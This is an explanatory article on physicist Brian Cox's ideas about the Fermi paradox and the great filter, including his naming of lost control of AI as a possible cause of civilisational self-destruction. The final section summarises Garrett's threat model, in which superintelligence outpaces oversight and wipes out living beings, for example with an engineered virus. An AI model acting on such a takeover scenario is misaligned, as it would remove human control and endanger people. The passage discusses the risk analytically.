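# Brian Cox on artificial intelligence as a possible great filter

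## Brian Cox, the Fermi paradox and the great filter

Brian Cox (born 1968) is a British particle physicist who presents science programmes for the BBC. He has suggested that civilisations may destroy themselves because their technology outgrows their politics, and he has named loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) as one way this could happen. This is a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found a sign of another civilisation even though the galaxy is ancient and has a very large number of planets. His own best guess, though, is that complex life is rare.

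Cox was a musician before he became a physicist. By his own account, reprinted on the website Greater Mancunians, he left the rock band Dare in 1991 and worked as sound engineer and driver for the group D:Ream while waiting for his physics course at the University of Manchester to begin. In 1992 D:Ream's singer asked him to mime the keyboard part on a television show, and he stayed with the band, which later had a number one hit with "Things Can Only Get Better". He received his degree in 1995 and his doctorate in 1998, and became a professor at Manchester in 2009. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Brian Cox CBE FRS*, he has worked mainly on diffractive scattering (collisions that leave at least one of the particles more or less intact) at laboratories in Hamburg, Chicago and Geneva. More recently he has worked on black holes, and in 2022 he published a book about them with his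 Manchester colleague Jeff Forshaw.

His BBC series run from *Wonders of the Solar System* (2010) to *Solar System* (2024), and he co-hosts *The Infinite Monkey Cage* on Radio 4. He was the first Royal Society Professor for Public Engagement in Science from 2015 until 2025, when Mark Miodownik was appointed to succeed him (Royal Society, 2025). He is not an AI researcher, and in *Brian Cox and Jeff Forshaw* (Hattersley, 2023) he describes himself as a physicist.

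### The Fermi paradox and the great silence

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio retell the story in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. On a visit to the Los Alamos laboratory in the 1950s, Fermi was walking to lunch with three colleagues when one of them mentioned a cartoon about aliens stealing New York's public trash cans. Over the meal, Fermi suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?" People still disagree about what he meant. The usual interpretation is that he was surprised other civilisations had left no trace, since by a simple estimate an advanced civilisation would have had ample time to reach every part of the galaxy.

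The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a craft moving at one hundredth of the speed of light would cross it in ten million years. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, more than a thousand times that. Cox told Thought Economics that the paradox has "a great deal of force". He estimates that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and around 10 billion potentially Earth-like worlds, perhaps more or fewer. He finds it hard to see why nobody would have noticed if even one civilisation had got ahead of humanity and started to travel or sent out self-copying machines.

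Astronomers call the failure to find any sign of other civilizations the great silence. It becomes a paradox only for someone who also expects the galaxy to be full of them. If the silence means only that radio telescopes have picked up nothing, it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cox himself says that the search has not gone on for long and is not very sensitive. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) likewise states that a null result from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, carries scientific weight if the probability of a detection was large.

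### The Drake equation

The expectation of a full galaxy usually comes from a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals could be reaching Earth now:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The term fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that build technology detectable from afar. L is the number of years such a civilisation remains detectable.

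Astronomers have measured the first three terms of the Drake equation. They know almost nothing about the fractions for life and technology, and Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, doubt that remote observation will easily determine them. A person can therefore get almost any value of N, the number of detectable civilizations, by choosing different values for these fractions.

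Self-destruction enters the equation through L. The factors before it multiply to give the rate at which civilisations appear. Suppose one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every thousand years. If each lasts 200 years, N is 0.2 and the galaxy is empty most of the time, but if each lasts a million years, N is 1,000. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, argues that L is the most important factor in practice, partly because it also limits how far a civilisation can spread before it ends. He simulated civilisations that expand through the galaxy during their spacefaring lifetimes and took the share of the galaxy's volume that they occupy together as the probability of direct contact. Over a large range of values, that share stays low enough for him to speak of only a "weak" Fermi paradox.

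*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes a more radical objection, which is that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each term in the Drake equation instead of a range. Suppose there are 10 billion planets, and the chance that a planet produces a civilisation is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a trillion. The average of those two chances gives an expected 5,000 civilisations, which makes the silence look astonishing. But there is a 50 per cent chance that the lower figure is correct, in which case the galaxy is almost certainly empty. With realistic ranges for every term, Sandberg and his co-authors find a substantial probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe, and they see no need to invent mechanisms by which civilisations inevitably fail.

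This seems right about how surprised we should be. But if the galaxy is empty, some factor in the product really is tiny, whether or not anyone should have expected it, and we can still ask which one.

### Hanson's great filter

The economist Robin Hanson asked that question in *The Great Filter* (1998). He describes a path of nine steps, though he does not claim the list is complete: a suitable star system; something that reproduces, such as RNA; simple cells; complex cells, including eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and make up all animals, plants and fungi; sexual reproduction; multicellular life; tool-using animals with big brains; humanity's present state; and an explosion of colonisation across space.

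Much of the argument depends on the last step. Hanson needs only a few members of a few civilisations to try to expand, because those who spread soon outnumber those who stay at home. He expects the results to be visible, for instance as swarms of solar collectors that change the light of a star. Yet the asteroid belt, Jupiter, the nearby stars and other galaxies all look like the products of dead physical processes. He concludes that "one or more of these steps are very improbable", and uses the term "great filter" for whatever stands between dead matter and a lasting, spreading civilisation.

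This is also a reply to critics who object that the search has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues heard that objection at the astronomers' symposium from which their paper comes, and replied that we would have noticed a colonisation explosion by now without having to listen patiently for signals. Their reply depends on Hanson's premise about expansion. If travel between the stars is effectively impossible, as he concedes it might be, there is less of a filter to explain.

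The reasoning comes down to one product. Let n be the number of suitable planets, and let each p be the probability that a planet which has got through the previous step also gets through the next. Then

expected number of visible civilisations = n × p1 × p2 × … × pk

If people look and see none, the expected number is unlikely to be much above one, so the product of the probabilities can hardly be much larger than 1/n, which is very small when n is large.

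The great filter could consist of several unlikely steps rather than one nearly impossible one. Hanson illustrates this with the roughly 10^22 stars in the observable universe and eleven steps: the right star and planet, nine biological steps, and a final step in which a civilisation avoids destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation. If each step has a 1 per cent chance, a star's chance of passing all eleven is 10^-22, and the expected number of visible civilisations is about one. In this illustration, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of getting through the final step.

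Hanson shows that the time each step took on Earth, as recorded in fossils, is poor evidence of how unlikely the hardest steps were. In his example, a burglar has one hour to pick five locks in sequence by trial and error. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so he will almost always run out of time. The rare burglars who succeed spend on average about 0.01 and 0.08 hours on the two easy locks, and 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on the three hard ones. The 100-hour lock takes them no longer than the 10-hour lock because anyone it delays for longer runs out of time. Humanity is in the position of the successful burglar, since any species that can ask how hard the steps were lives on a planet where every earlier step happened in time.

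### Early and late filters

An early filter is one that humanity has already passed, and a late filter is one still ahead. The table gives an example of each. Its figures are invented, though the count of 10 billion planets is based on Cox's rough estimate for the galaxy.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable planets | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Chance that simple life appears | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
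| Chance that complex cells then evolve | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that a technological species then evolves | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected technological civilisations | 1 | 10 million |
| Chance that such a civilisation survives and spreads visibly | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 million |
| Expected visible civilisations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns have the same bottom row and the same probability of seeing nothing, about 61 per cent. Someone who thought the two columns equally likely before looking at the sky should therefore still think so after finding it silent. Silence supports the claim that the product is small but gives no evidence about which factor makes it small.

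Humanity has already passed the steps up to and including technology, so only the chance of surviving and spreading still matters to it. In the first column that chance is 50%. In the second it is so low that, of the ten million civilisations that have reached humanity's stage, probably none survived and spread. A late filter could be anything that permanently keeps a civilisation from spreading, though extinction is the obvious possibility.

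Finding complex life on a second planet would be strong evidence for the late-filter column, in which 100 million planets in the galaxy develop complex cells, compared with about ten in the early-filter column. Finding bacteria would not distinguish the two columns, which treat simple life alike, but it would rule out a third possibility, that the origin of life itself is the improbable step. Each early step that proves easy leaves more of the filter ahead, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Wilman and colleagues quote, hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." Martian life would need to have arisen independently of life on Earth, however, because if rocks had carried microbes from one planet to the other, biologists would still know of only one origin of life.

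Signals from other civilisations are harder to interpret. Hanson regards them as bad news, and worse the nearer their source, whereas Wilman and colleagues think that abundant traces of alien technology would put the filter in the past. Both can be right, because the implication depends on how advanced the senders are. Many civilisations at humanity's level would show that this level is easy to reach, so a later obstacle would have to explain the absence of larger ones. But if a civilisation had spread over a large region, that would show that such obstacles can be overcome. Hanson (2021) makes an exception for very large civilisations in the title of a later post, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*.

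So far, the evidence comes only from Earth. According to Wilman and colleagues, the eukaryotic cell is the most common candidate for an early filter. Life emerged more than 3.8 billion years ago, but the oldest eukaryotic fossils date from around 1.78 billion years ago. All eukaryotes also descend from a common ancestor, which suggests that the step succeeded only once. Some biologists dispute that it was so improbable or so special, and the analogy of the burglar's locks illustrates why the long delay is not reliable evidence of difficulty. Hanson also thinks that most of the filter probably lies in biological steps, mainly because he believes people understand them least.

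He also argues that self-destruction can explain a late filter only if it ends almost every civilisation, even though these civilisations have never met and may have little in common. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that nuclear war or ecological collapse spares only one world in a million at humanity's stage. Even that would account for only a factor of 10^6 out of the 10^22 he has to explain. A late filter could be less reliable if it had to explain only a single galaxy, but it would still have to destroy most civilisations. In the late-filter column above, a danger that destroyed nine civilisations in ten would still leave a million to be seen.

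## 2014 to 2023: Cox's warning about technology and the AI debates he chaired

In his BBC series *Human Universe* (2014), Cox answered Fermi's question with an early filter, though he didn't call it that. The third episode, "Are We Alone?", aired on 21 October 2014. According to the synopsis in TVEpGuides' *Are We Alone?* (2014), it looked at what a civilisation needs to evolve, including a benign star, a habitable planet, the spontaneous appearance of life and a great deal of time. Cox said in the series that the galaxy has only ever had one advanced technological civilisation, adding "We are unique" (quoted in SciFi Bloggers' *Is Brian Cox Small-Minded?*).

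Some people took this to mean that humanity is alone in the universe. Champion (2014) reports in the Independent that Cox corrected them on Twitter, saying he had meant only civilisations in the Milky Way, not all life in the universe. His argument, which allowed that simple organisms could be common, relied on two freak events on Earth: the merger of two cells that made complex life possible and the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

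Cox explained why he limited the question to one galaxy in the BBC's *Where is everybody?*, a conversation with three colleagues from Manchester. He reasoned that if the universe is infinite, we are not alone, so the question is only worth asking about somewhere finite. Astronomers had told him that the Milky Way has about 20 billion Earth-like planets, an estimate based on Kepler space telescope data, but biologists were less encouraging. Cox admitted that he had assumed a "march to complexity" until Matthew Cobb told him that evolution was more like a series of accidents. Susanne Shultz agreed about the accidents but surprised Cox and Cobb by saying she thought that, once a planet has something like a mammal, something like a human being is not so improbable.

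They also disagreed about what humanity's existence proves. Shultz said that the chance of a planet producing a civilisation must be at least one in 20 billion, because it has happened once, and Richard Battye thought it was probably much larger. Cox replied that the chance could be one in 100 billion and a civilisation could still arise on one of the 20 billion planets. He was right, because at those odds a galaxy has about an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one civilisation, and observers exist only in galaxies where that has happened.

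### The Sunday Times remarks of October 2016

Two years later Cox gave the Sunday Times a different answer, before the publication of *Universal: A Guide to the Cosmos*, which he wrote with Jeff Forshaw. HuffPost UK's *Brian Cox Explains Why He Thinks We'll Never Find Aliens* reports that he suggested one solution to the Fermi paradox is that nobody can "run a world that has the power to destroy itself" when only global cooperation can prevent the disaster. He added that the growth of science and engineering may be something that "inevitably outstrips the development of political expertise", and that humanity could be approaching that position.

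Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A civilisation that becomes technologically advanced gains the power to destroy itself.
2. It can prevent this only by cooperating across the whole planet.
3. Its technical power always grows faster than its political skill, and the gap does not close in time.
4. The disaster that follows is so complete, and comes so early, that nobody is left to spread to other stars.

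Cox more or less stated the first three steps. The fourth is implicit, but the argument needs it to explain the silence, since a civilisation that collapses and recovers can still spread later. Human history gives some support to the first two steps. The third is much harder to support, because it is a claim about every civilisation and the only known example is still in progress.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the third step. If an advanced civilisation has a one in a thousand chance of destroying itself each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. If the risk starts at the same level but halves every century as institutions improve, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. So a civilisation does not have to get its politics right immediately, as long as the risk falls fast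 enough. Cox's suggestion works as a late filter only if almost no civilisation can reduce the risk that fast.

A 2018 essay in the New Statesman offers a reason, which Cox had not given, why all civilisations would fail. Competition drives evolution, and competition between peoples and nations also drove the development of technology. A species that has spent four billion years learning to outcompete its rivals may be unable to stop, even when everyone would gain from an agreement on emissions or weapons, because refusing to collaborate always brings a momentary advantage. This would apply to other civilisations if evolution works by competition everywhere, so it is a better argument than pointing to human politics. But evolution has also produced much cooperation, and states do sometimes keep agreements that put them at some disadvantage. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect difficulty,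 but does not show that failure is inevitable.

Cox and Forshaw don't seem to have regarded the problem as hopeless either. According to HuffPost UK, they wanted politicians to think more like scientists and base their views on evidence when dealing with problems such as climate change. Cox said scientists who care about understanding nature should be delighted when someone proves them wrong, and Forshaw thought politicians should be just as delighted when someone proposes a better policy. This advice would be pointless if political expertise were bound to fall behind, so the remarks make more sense as a warning than as a prediction.

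Much of the press coverage dropped Cox's qualifiers, "one solution" and "may". HuffPost UK ran a headline about why Cox "thinks we'll never find aliens", and its article said he believed that any alien civilisation is "destined to wipe itself out shortly after it evolves". The article attributes this to the Sunday Times, so the stronger version may have started there. Nature World News (2016) reported him as saying that mankind will never see alien life. Futurism's *Brian Cox* said he believes that intelligent life destroys itself as soon as it is advanced, and a Big Think article said he had "sided with" one of the common answers.

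Others were more careful. Hale (2016), in *Brian Cox Explains Why We Haven't Seen Aliens Yet*, wrote that there is "a chance" that aliens wipe themselves out, and HuffPost's *Maybe We Can't Find Space Aliens Because They Got Snuffed Out* kept the word "might". The New Statesman essay also presented self-destruction as one of two solutions that Cox had offered, along with the idea that complex life is a fluke. Cox can hardly have been sure in 2016 that all other civilisations had destroyed themselves, since he had told BBC viewers in 2014 that the galaxy has never had another one.

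Cox did not name a particular technology in the remarks these outlets quote. HuffPost's American article mentions nuclear war, runaway climate change and unspecified threats that grow as technology advances, but not AI.

### The message to Cop26

In 2021 Cox recorded a video introduction for Cop26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. He describes it in Big Think's *Why alien civilizations may bloom and die unseen*, a later lecture in which he does name AI as a possible cause of self-destruction. The organisers gave him one minute to address world leaders. He asked them to assume that humanity is the only civilisation in the Milky Way, and perhaps the only one there will ever be. Earth would then be "the only island of meaning in a sea of 400 billion suns", and anyone who destroyed it might destroy meaning in the galaxy for ever, an argument he asked them to discuss.

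He had said much the same to journalists that October, at the launch of his BBC series *Universe*. Mind Matters' *Physicist* (2021) notes that Tara Conlan covered the launch for the Guardian on 19 October, and thinc.blog's *No Planet B. No, Really* (2021) reproduces her report. Cox called it "a reasonable working assumption" that there are very few civilisations per galaxy, and said almost every biologist he spoke to expected life elsewhere to be "slime at best". He said that if humanity destroyed itself, through nuclear war or otherwise, whoever pressed the button might eliminate meaning in the galaxy, and that world leaders might need to know that. The Daily Mail's *NO ONE WOULD BE LESS SURPRISED THAN ME A FLYING SAUCER CAME* has a nearly identical remark from an interview about the same series.

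*Climate change threatens to ‘wipe meaning’ from the galaxy* (2021), an article in the student newspaper The Boar, identifies two assumptions behind this: that meaning comes from conscious thought, and that humans are the only intelligent life in the galaxy. Saying "for ever" also assumes that no other intelligent species will evolve later, on Earth or elsewhere, which Cox qualified with "perhaps". None of these assumptions is certain, and the first is a philosophical claim that astronomy cannot settle. Still, even a moderate chance that Earth is the only place in the galaxy with intelligent life would be a reason to take more care of it.

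He has used the argument in other settings. In The Irish Times' *Brian Cox on Trump, climate change and intelligent life*, he says that the difficulty of getting from simple life to civilisation may make Earth incredibly valuable, and that it is ludicrous for Donald Trump to gamble with the environment instead of playing safe. In October 2022 he told a sustainability conference in Australia that humanity might end itself through inaction as well as deliberate action. He also said that science had shown that people are physically insignificant, but that it may also have shown that they are "indescribably valuable" (CommBank, 2022).

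In the Guardian's report, Cox also mentioned the great filter by name. He described it as the idea that civilisations do not last long, perhaps because "our wisdom lags behind our knowledge or capability", and wondered whether they have a natural lifetime. This repeats the 2016 suggestion, with climate change as one of the challenges and again no mention of AI.

These two ideas are rival explanations of the great silence, though they are easy to confuse because both end in a plea to look after the planet. The rarity of civilisations concerns how much humanity would lose, while a late filter concerns how likely the loss is. If the rarity of complex life explains the silence, the case for worrying about nuclear war or the climate has to rest on what people know about weapons and the climate, not on the absence of aliens.

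### Chairing the debates on AI

During these years Cox also chaired public discussions of AI, mostly for the Royal Society. As chair he asked experts questions, many of them from the audience. Those questions, and the ones the organisers advertised, are not evidence of what he believed.

The first was a "Science Matters" event on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data how to do a task. Robohub posted the video on 11 January 2017 (*Brian Cox presents Science Matters*, 2017). The Royal Society's *Brian Cox presents Science Matters* lists the panel as the Cambridge computer networks researcher Jon Crowcroft, the Bath AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, the roboticists Sabine Hauert of Bristol and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and the Oxford statistician Peter Donnelly. In its advertisement, the Society asked when machines would be able to explain themselves,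 and whether people should worry about an AI taking over the world or whether machine learning presented bigger and more imminent challenges.

Riach reported on the evening in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Imperial's student newspaper, and came away reassured. The experts were far from building anything like the humanoid robot in the film *Ex Machina*, on which Shanahan had been the scientific adviser. A machine had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, but it could do nothing else. The panel admitted that the most powerful systems often gave them almost no information about how they reached their results, but said the design of these machines limited them to the tasks people set them. Most of the predictions were about medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and public services. When someone in the audience asked which jobs were safe, the speakers suggested plumbers,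 electricians, carers and people in creative work.

This reassurance depended on the machines being narrow, since it matters less that nobody can follow a system's reasoning if the system can only play a board game. The argument does not hold for today's general-purpose models, which can write software, browse the web and act on a user's behalf, but it was common among specialists in 2017. At a debate that November, summarised in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The impact on society of machine learning* (2017), Chris Bishop of Microsoft Research said that machine learning was still far short of general human intelligence. The technology investor Mike Lynch thought the world had much more to fear from evil people than from machines.

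Claire Craig, the Royal Society's director of science policy, spoke at the same debate about the Society's research on public opinion. For its 2017 report on machine learning, the Society had combined a survey with public discussions, and it had also held a popular event with Cox at the Royal Festival Hall. Only 9 per cent of people recognised the term "machine learning". The Society later rounded this figure to one in ten in announcements that don't include the survey's sample size or method. Craig said more people understood applications such as speech recognition.

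Some people in the discussions wanted a human involved in every important decision, while others thought a tired and overworked doctor might make worse diagnoses than a machine. The Society recommended against a single system of governance for machine learning and preferred rules for particular uses, such as transport.

In 2018 Cox interviewed Eric Schmidt at the Science Museum in London for a BBC webcast. Schmidt had been executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and was by then its technical adviser. Nearly all the opinions in Highfield's account in *The past, present and future of artificial intelligence* are Schmidt's. He thought that AI should benefit the many and not the few, that its developers should work "in the sunlight" and not in a military laboratory, and that governments should spend more on basic research to compete with Russia and China. He said that nobody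 fully understood the mathematics of neural networks, so people should not use them for life-critical decisions. He also expected computers to start designing the networks themselves, since the job was becoming too hard for humans.

Highfield's account doesn't mention AI taking over. It begins with the complaint that governments and regulators are struggling to keep up with new advances, which is close to what Cox had said about political expertise in 2016, but Highfield does not report Cox making the connection. The only remark he quotes from Cox is a joke about switching off the web, which Cox made beside the computer on which Tim Berners-Lee first ran it. Highfield also notes that Google was a principal funder of the gallery where they were talking.

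DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sponsored "You and AI", a series of Royal Society public events that ran through 2018. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave the opening talk on 30 April. In the Royal Society's announcement (2018), he said that making a positive impact depended on the quality of public debate as well as on algorithms and data. Angela McLean, who chaired the steering group for the lectures, said that society could harness AI's potential only with the "buy-in" of the people it is meant to serve. Both the sponsor and the organisers therefore hoped the public would accept the technology, although the series also covered its risks.

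Cox chaired the final event on 11 December 2018 in the 2,000-seat hall of the Barbican Centre in London. The Royal Society's *Brian Cox and Jim al-Khalili to host final You and AI events* (2018) listed Donnelly again among the planned panellists, along with the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Vivienne Ming and Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. None of the three worked for DeepMind. The Barbican's *You and AI* (2018) invited people to send in questions, such as "Can AI tell a joke?" The broader subject was the challenges and opportunities that AI would bring in the next decade, and neither announcement mentioned a takeover.

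*The Infinite Monkey Cage*, the BBC radio programme that Cox presents with the comedian Robin Ince, has discussed some of the same subjects less solemnly. The guests in the episode *How I is AI?* were the mathematician Hannah Fry, the computer scientist Kate Devlin and the comedian Rufus Hound. They were asked whether phones would soon be smarter than their owners, whether AI might replace doctors, carers or even politicians, and whether it could produce wittier radio presenters who know more about particle physics.

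Cox returned to the subject in 2025 with *A Question of Science*, a podcast that BBC Studios makes for the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. In *Professor Brian Cox presents new science podcast* (2025), he explains that the podcast puts real audience questions to people who have often spent a lifetime looking for the answers. The panel for the Francis Crick Institute's *Can We Harness A.I. For Good?* (2025) included the machine learning researchers Adrian Weller and Neil Lawrence, the novelist Jeanette Winterson, and Steph Wright, who heads the Scottish AI Alliance. The audience asked who is in charge of AI, how people can control it, and whether it creates new problems or amplifies old ones. Another recording on 1 July 2026, listed in the van der Schaar Lab's *How is AI transforming medicine?* (2026), covered drug discovery and patient care.

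## Cox's great filter lecture: AI as one possible cause of self-destruction

In a lecture on the Fermi paradox that Big Think published on 4 March 2026, Cox names AI as a possible cause of self-destruction. He made the remark in 2023 or a little earlier, so it isn't evidence of what he thought in 2026. In the lecture he speaks of the Cop26 summit of November 2021 as recent, and he says the same things word for word in a longer interview, Big Think's *Why black holes could hold the secret to time and space* (2025), which Big Think dated to 2023. A shorter cut, Big Think's *Why haven’t we found aliens* (2023), was online by 29 September 2023.

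At a VMworld technology conference in Barcelona, Cox also drew a parallel between the Fermi paradox and the question of whether anyone can build an AI as intelligent as a person, according to Computer Weekly's *Professor Brian Cox discusses aliens and the risks of tech advances*.

### The explanations Cox surveys

Most of the lecture surveys other people's answers. Cox begins with the stability of planets. Life on Earth took almost four billion years to get from cells to a civilisation, and nothing wiped it out in that time. The Sun's output didn't change too much, no nearby star exploded violently enough to sterilise the Earth, and the impact that killed the large dinosaurs did not kill everything else. Perhaps no other planet in the galaxy has been so lucky. This idea is usually called the rare Earth hypothesis, but Cox prefers to talk about a rare solar system, because a planet orbiting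 a pair of stars might never have a stable climate for long enough.

Aliens might also be here already. Cox says probes the size of an iPhone could be all over the solar system and we would have no way of detecting them. Or aliens might be hiding, either from fear of one another (the "dark forest" hypothesis) or because they think it wrong to interfere. He finds this hard to believe because humans have beamed the Arecibo message at the stars and sent out the Voyager craft with maps showing where the Sun is.

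Another possibility is that civilisations never overlap. Cox once visited Frank Drake when one of Drake's rare orchids was in flower, which it is for a day or two each year. Drake suggested that civilisations might be like that, each flowering and dying before the next one appears.

Finally, the distances may be too great for signals or spacecraft to cross. (Cox says the other side of the galaxy is 20 to 40 million light years away, which must be a slip, as the whole galaxy is only about 100,000 light years across.) His argument against this explanation later becomes a problem for the idea that AI is the filter.

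### Von Neumann probes

A von Neumann probe is a machine that travels to another star system, copies itself there and sends the copies onward. Cox imagines "some kind of AI" capable of doing this, with one probe becoming two, then four, then eight. He says that once one probe has worked, probes will inevitably cover the galaxy in a few tens of millions of years, or perhaps a hundred million, even with present rocket technology.

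The probes would outnumber the galaxy's stars long before they could reach them all. After 39 doublings there would be about 550 billion probes, compared with 400 billion stars. If they travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, each hop is ten light years, and each probe takes 500 years to make its copies, then a generation lasts 1,500 years and 39 generations take less than 60,000. But by that time no probe could be more than 390 light years from home, and there are only about a million stars within that distance, so most of the copies would have nowhere new to go. The time needed to cross the galaxy depends on the probes at the edge, which have to make 10,000 hops. That takes 15 million years, of which ten million are travel.

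| Speed | Travel time across 100,000 light years | Share of the galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1, about 17 km per second | 1.8 billion years | 14 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent of the speed of light | 100 million years | 0.8 per cent |
| 1 per cent of the speed of light | 10 million years | 0.08 per cent |

Cox's hundred million years therefore requires a speed of about 300 km per second, roughly 18 times that of Voyager 1, so he overestimates present rockets. This doesn't weaken his conclusion much, because even the 1.8 billion years needed at Voyager 1's speed is short compared with the age of the galaxy. Durability is a bigger problem at that speed, because each ten-light-year hop would take about 176,000 years and the machine would still have to work when it arrived.

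Faster probes need not require very much energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about what a large power station generates in half a day. Launching it would take more energy, since no launcher is perfectly efficient, and stopping at the destination is a further problem.

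*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes models in which expansion stalls as colonies die out, leaving large unvisited regions, one of which could contain the Earth. Ellery replies that these models concern settlers who need room, whereas exploring machines would go wherever they could find raw materials. Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that self-copying machines could overrun the galaxy, so advanced civilisations might refuse to build them. Ellery thinks designers could prevent runaway copying by limiting the number of generations.

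Cox calls the argument from probes "quite a persuasive argument", and infers from their absence that perhaps no civilisation has ever got as far as launching one. He adds that this holds only if we could detect them, but he has just said that we couldn't detect a probe the size of an iPhone. The absence of visible probes is strong evidence against machines that rebuild whole star systems, but much weaker evidence against small, quiet ones.

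### The late filter in the lecture

Cox then turns to a late filter, which would stop civilisations at roughly humanity's stage of development, with rockets, industry and nuclear weapons. He thinks the obstacle could be "our own stupidity" rather than technology, because he sees nothing in the laws of nature that rules out interstellar travel. It might take 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years, but even 100,000 years is "a blink of an eye" in the lifetime of a galaxy.

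Cox's reasoning is the same as in his 2016 remarks about science outstripping politics, but this time he gives examples. He says that a civilisation with the means to destroy itself may do so "essentially inexorably", and lists nuclear weapons, biological weapons and, more tentatively, "a lack of control of AI" as possible means. He does not explain how losing control of AI would lead to extinction, and the rest of his argument does not depend on the AI example.

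He cites as evidence the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and occasions in the 1980s when somebody could have launched nuclear weapons and didn't. He says humanity is "completely incapable" of coming together on climate change at the moment, and that it seems just as incapable of regulating biological weapons and AI. This overstates the failure on biological weapons, which most states have renounced by treaty since the 1970s, although the treaty has no inspection system. He concludes that it might be "almost a law of nature" that species able to build an industrial civilisation are too stupid to reach the stars.

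### The early filter he prefers

Cox then says, "My favorite's the other one." If he had to guess, he would say that we see no other civilisations because there aren't any and never have been. He repeats several times that this is a guess.

His reason is biological. For nearly three billion years, nothing on Earth was more complex than a single cell, and the eukaryotic cell seems to have evolved only once. Cox adds that civilisation may have developed unusually quickly on Earth. If a typical planet takes three or four times as long to get from cell to civilisation, it needs 12 to 16 billion years. That is longer than a star like the Sun lasts, and the upper end is longer than the universe has existed. He would not be surprised by microbes on Mars or under the ice of Europa, but he expects fewer than one civilisation per galaxy on average.

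This guess has its own weaknesses. Ellery notes that the "hard steps" model, in which intelligence depends on several very unlikely evolutionary events, has drawn criticism, and cites a 2025 reassessment by Mills and colleagues in *Science Advances*. We would also see a single surviving origin if complex cells had evolved several times and one lineage had crowded out the rest.

He has since joked about changing his mind, though it would be unfair to treat the joke as a retraction. In a post that Upworthy quotes, he writes that until recently he had guessed the answer lay in biology, but he increasingly suspects that civilisations are "crushed by the weight of knobheads" soon after they invent the internet.

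### Why near misses are weak evidence

The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that nuclear war was possible, but much weaker evidence for a great filter, which has to stop nearly every civilisation permanently. Cox himself says that these crises could have destroyed us "or at least" sent us back to the Stone Age, and a civilisation sent back to the Stone Age could recover. People went from stone tools to rockets in a little over 10,000 years. If 100,000 years is a very short time on a cosmic scale, a civilisation has time to collapse and recover several times and still travel to other stars.

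*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes two conditions that Nick Bostrom set for a technology to be the great filter: virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must eventually discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to existential disaster. The paper then models the risk from biotechnology. If a million people each have the means to end their civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year, the combined risk is one in a thousand a year. At that rate, half of all civilisations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would be left after 56,000 years.

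That is an extremely strong filter, but it is slow. At that rate, 37 per cent of civilisations last a thousand years, the shortest of Cox's estimates for interstellar travel. If they launch a von Neumann probe before they die, their extinction doesn't explain the Fermi paradox, because the probes carry on without them. Ellery points out more generally that a filter which comes after self-replicating probes is irrelevant to the paradox. A late filter therefore has to destroy civilisations before they launch probes, and AI looks like a better candidate for this than most.

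### Garrett's case that AI is the filter

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at Jodrell Bank and, like Cox, a member of the University of Manchester, makes the case directly in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on other planets. His paper came out after Cox's interview, and he credits earlier authors with proposing AI as a filter.

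Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. While AI still depends on its makers, rival groups will probably use it as a weapon, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Later, artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human intelligence) could outpace any oversight and come to see living things as a nuisance because they need energy and space. It could then get rid of them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

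Living on several planets would help, because people on one could survive a disaster on another and learn from it. But Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take many decades or even centuries, because AI is mainly a computing problem and space travel is limited by energy, materials and the human body. He expects the same order in every technological civilisation.

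From this he infers that a civilisation remains detectable by radio for about 100 to 200 years, which is L in the Drake equation. He takes the astronomical terms to multiply to about 0.1 and adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the terms covering life, intelligence and technology. This gives

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

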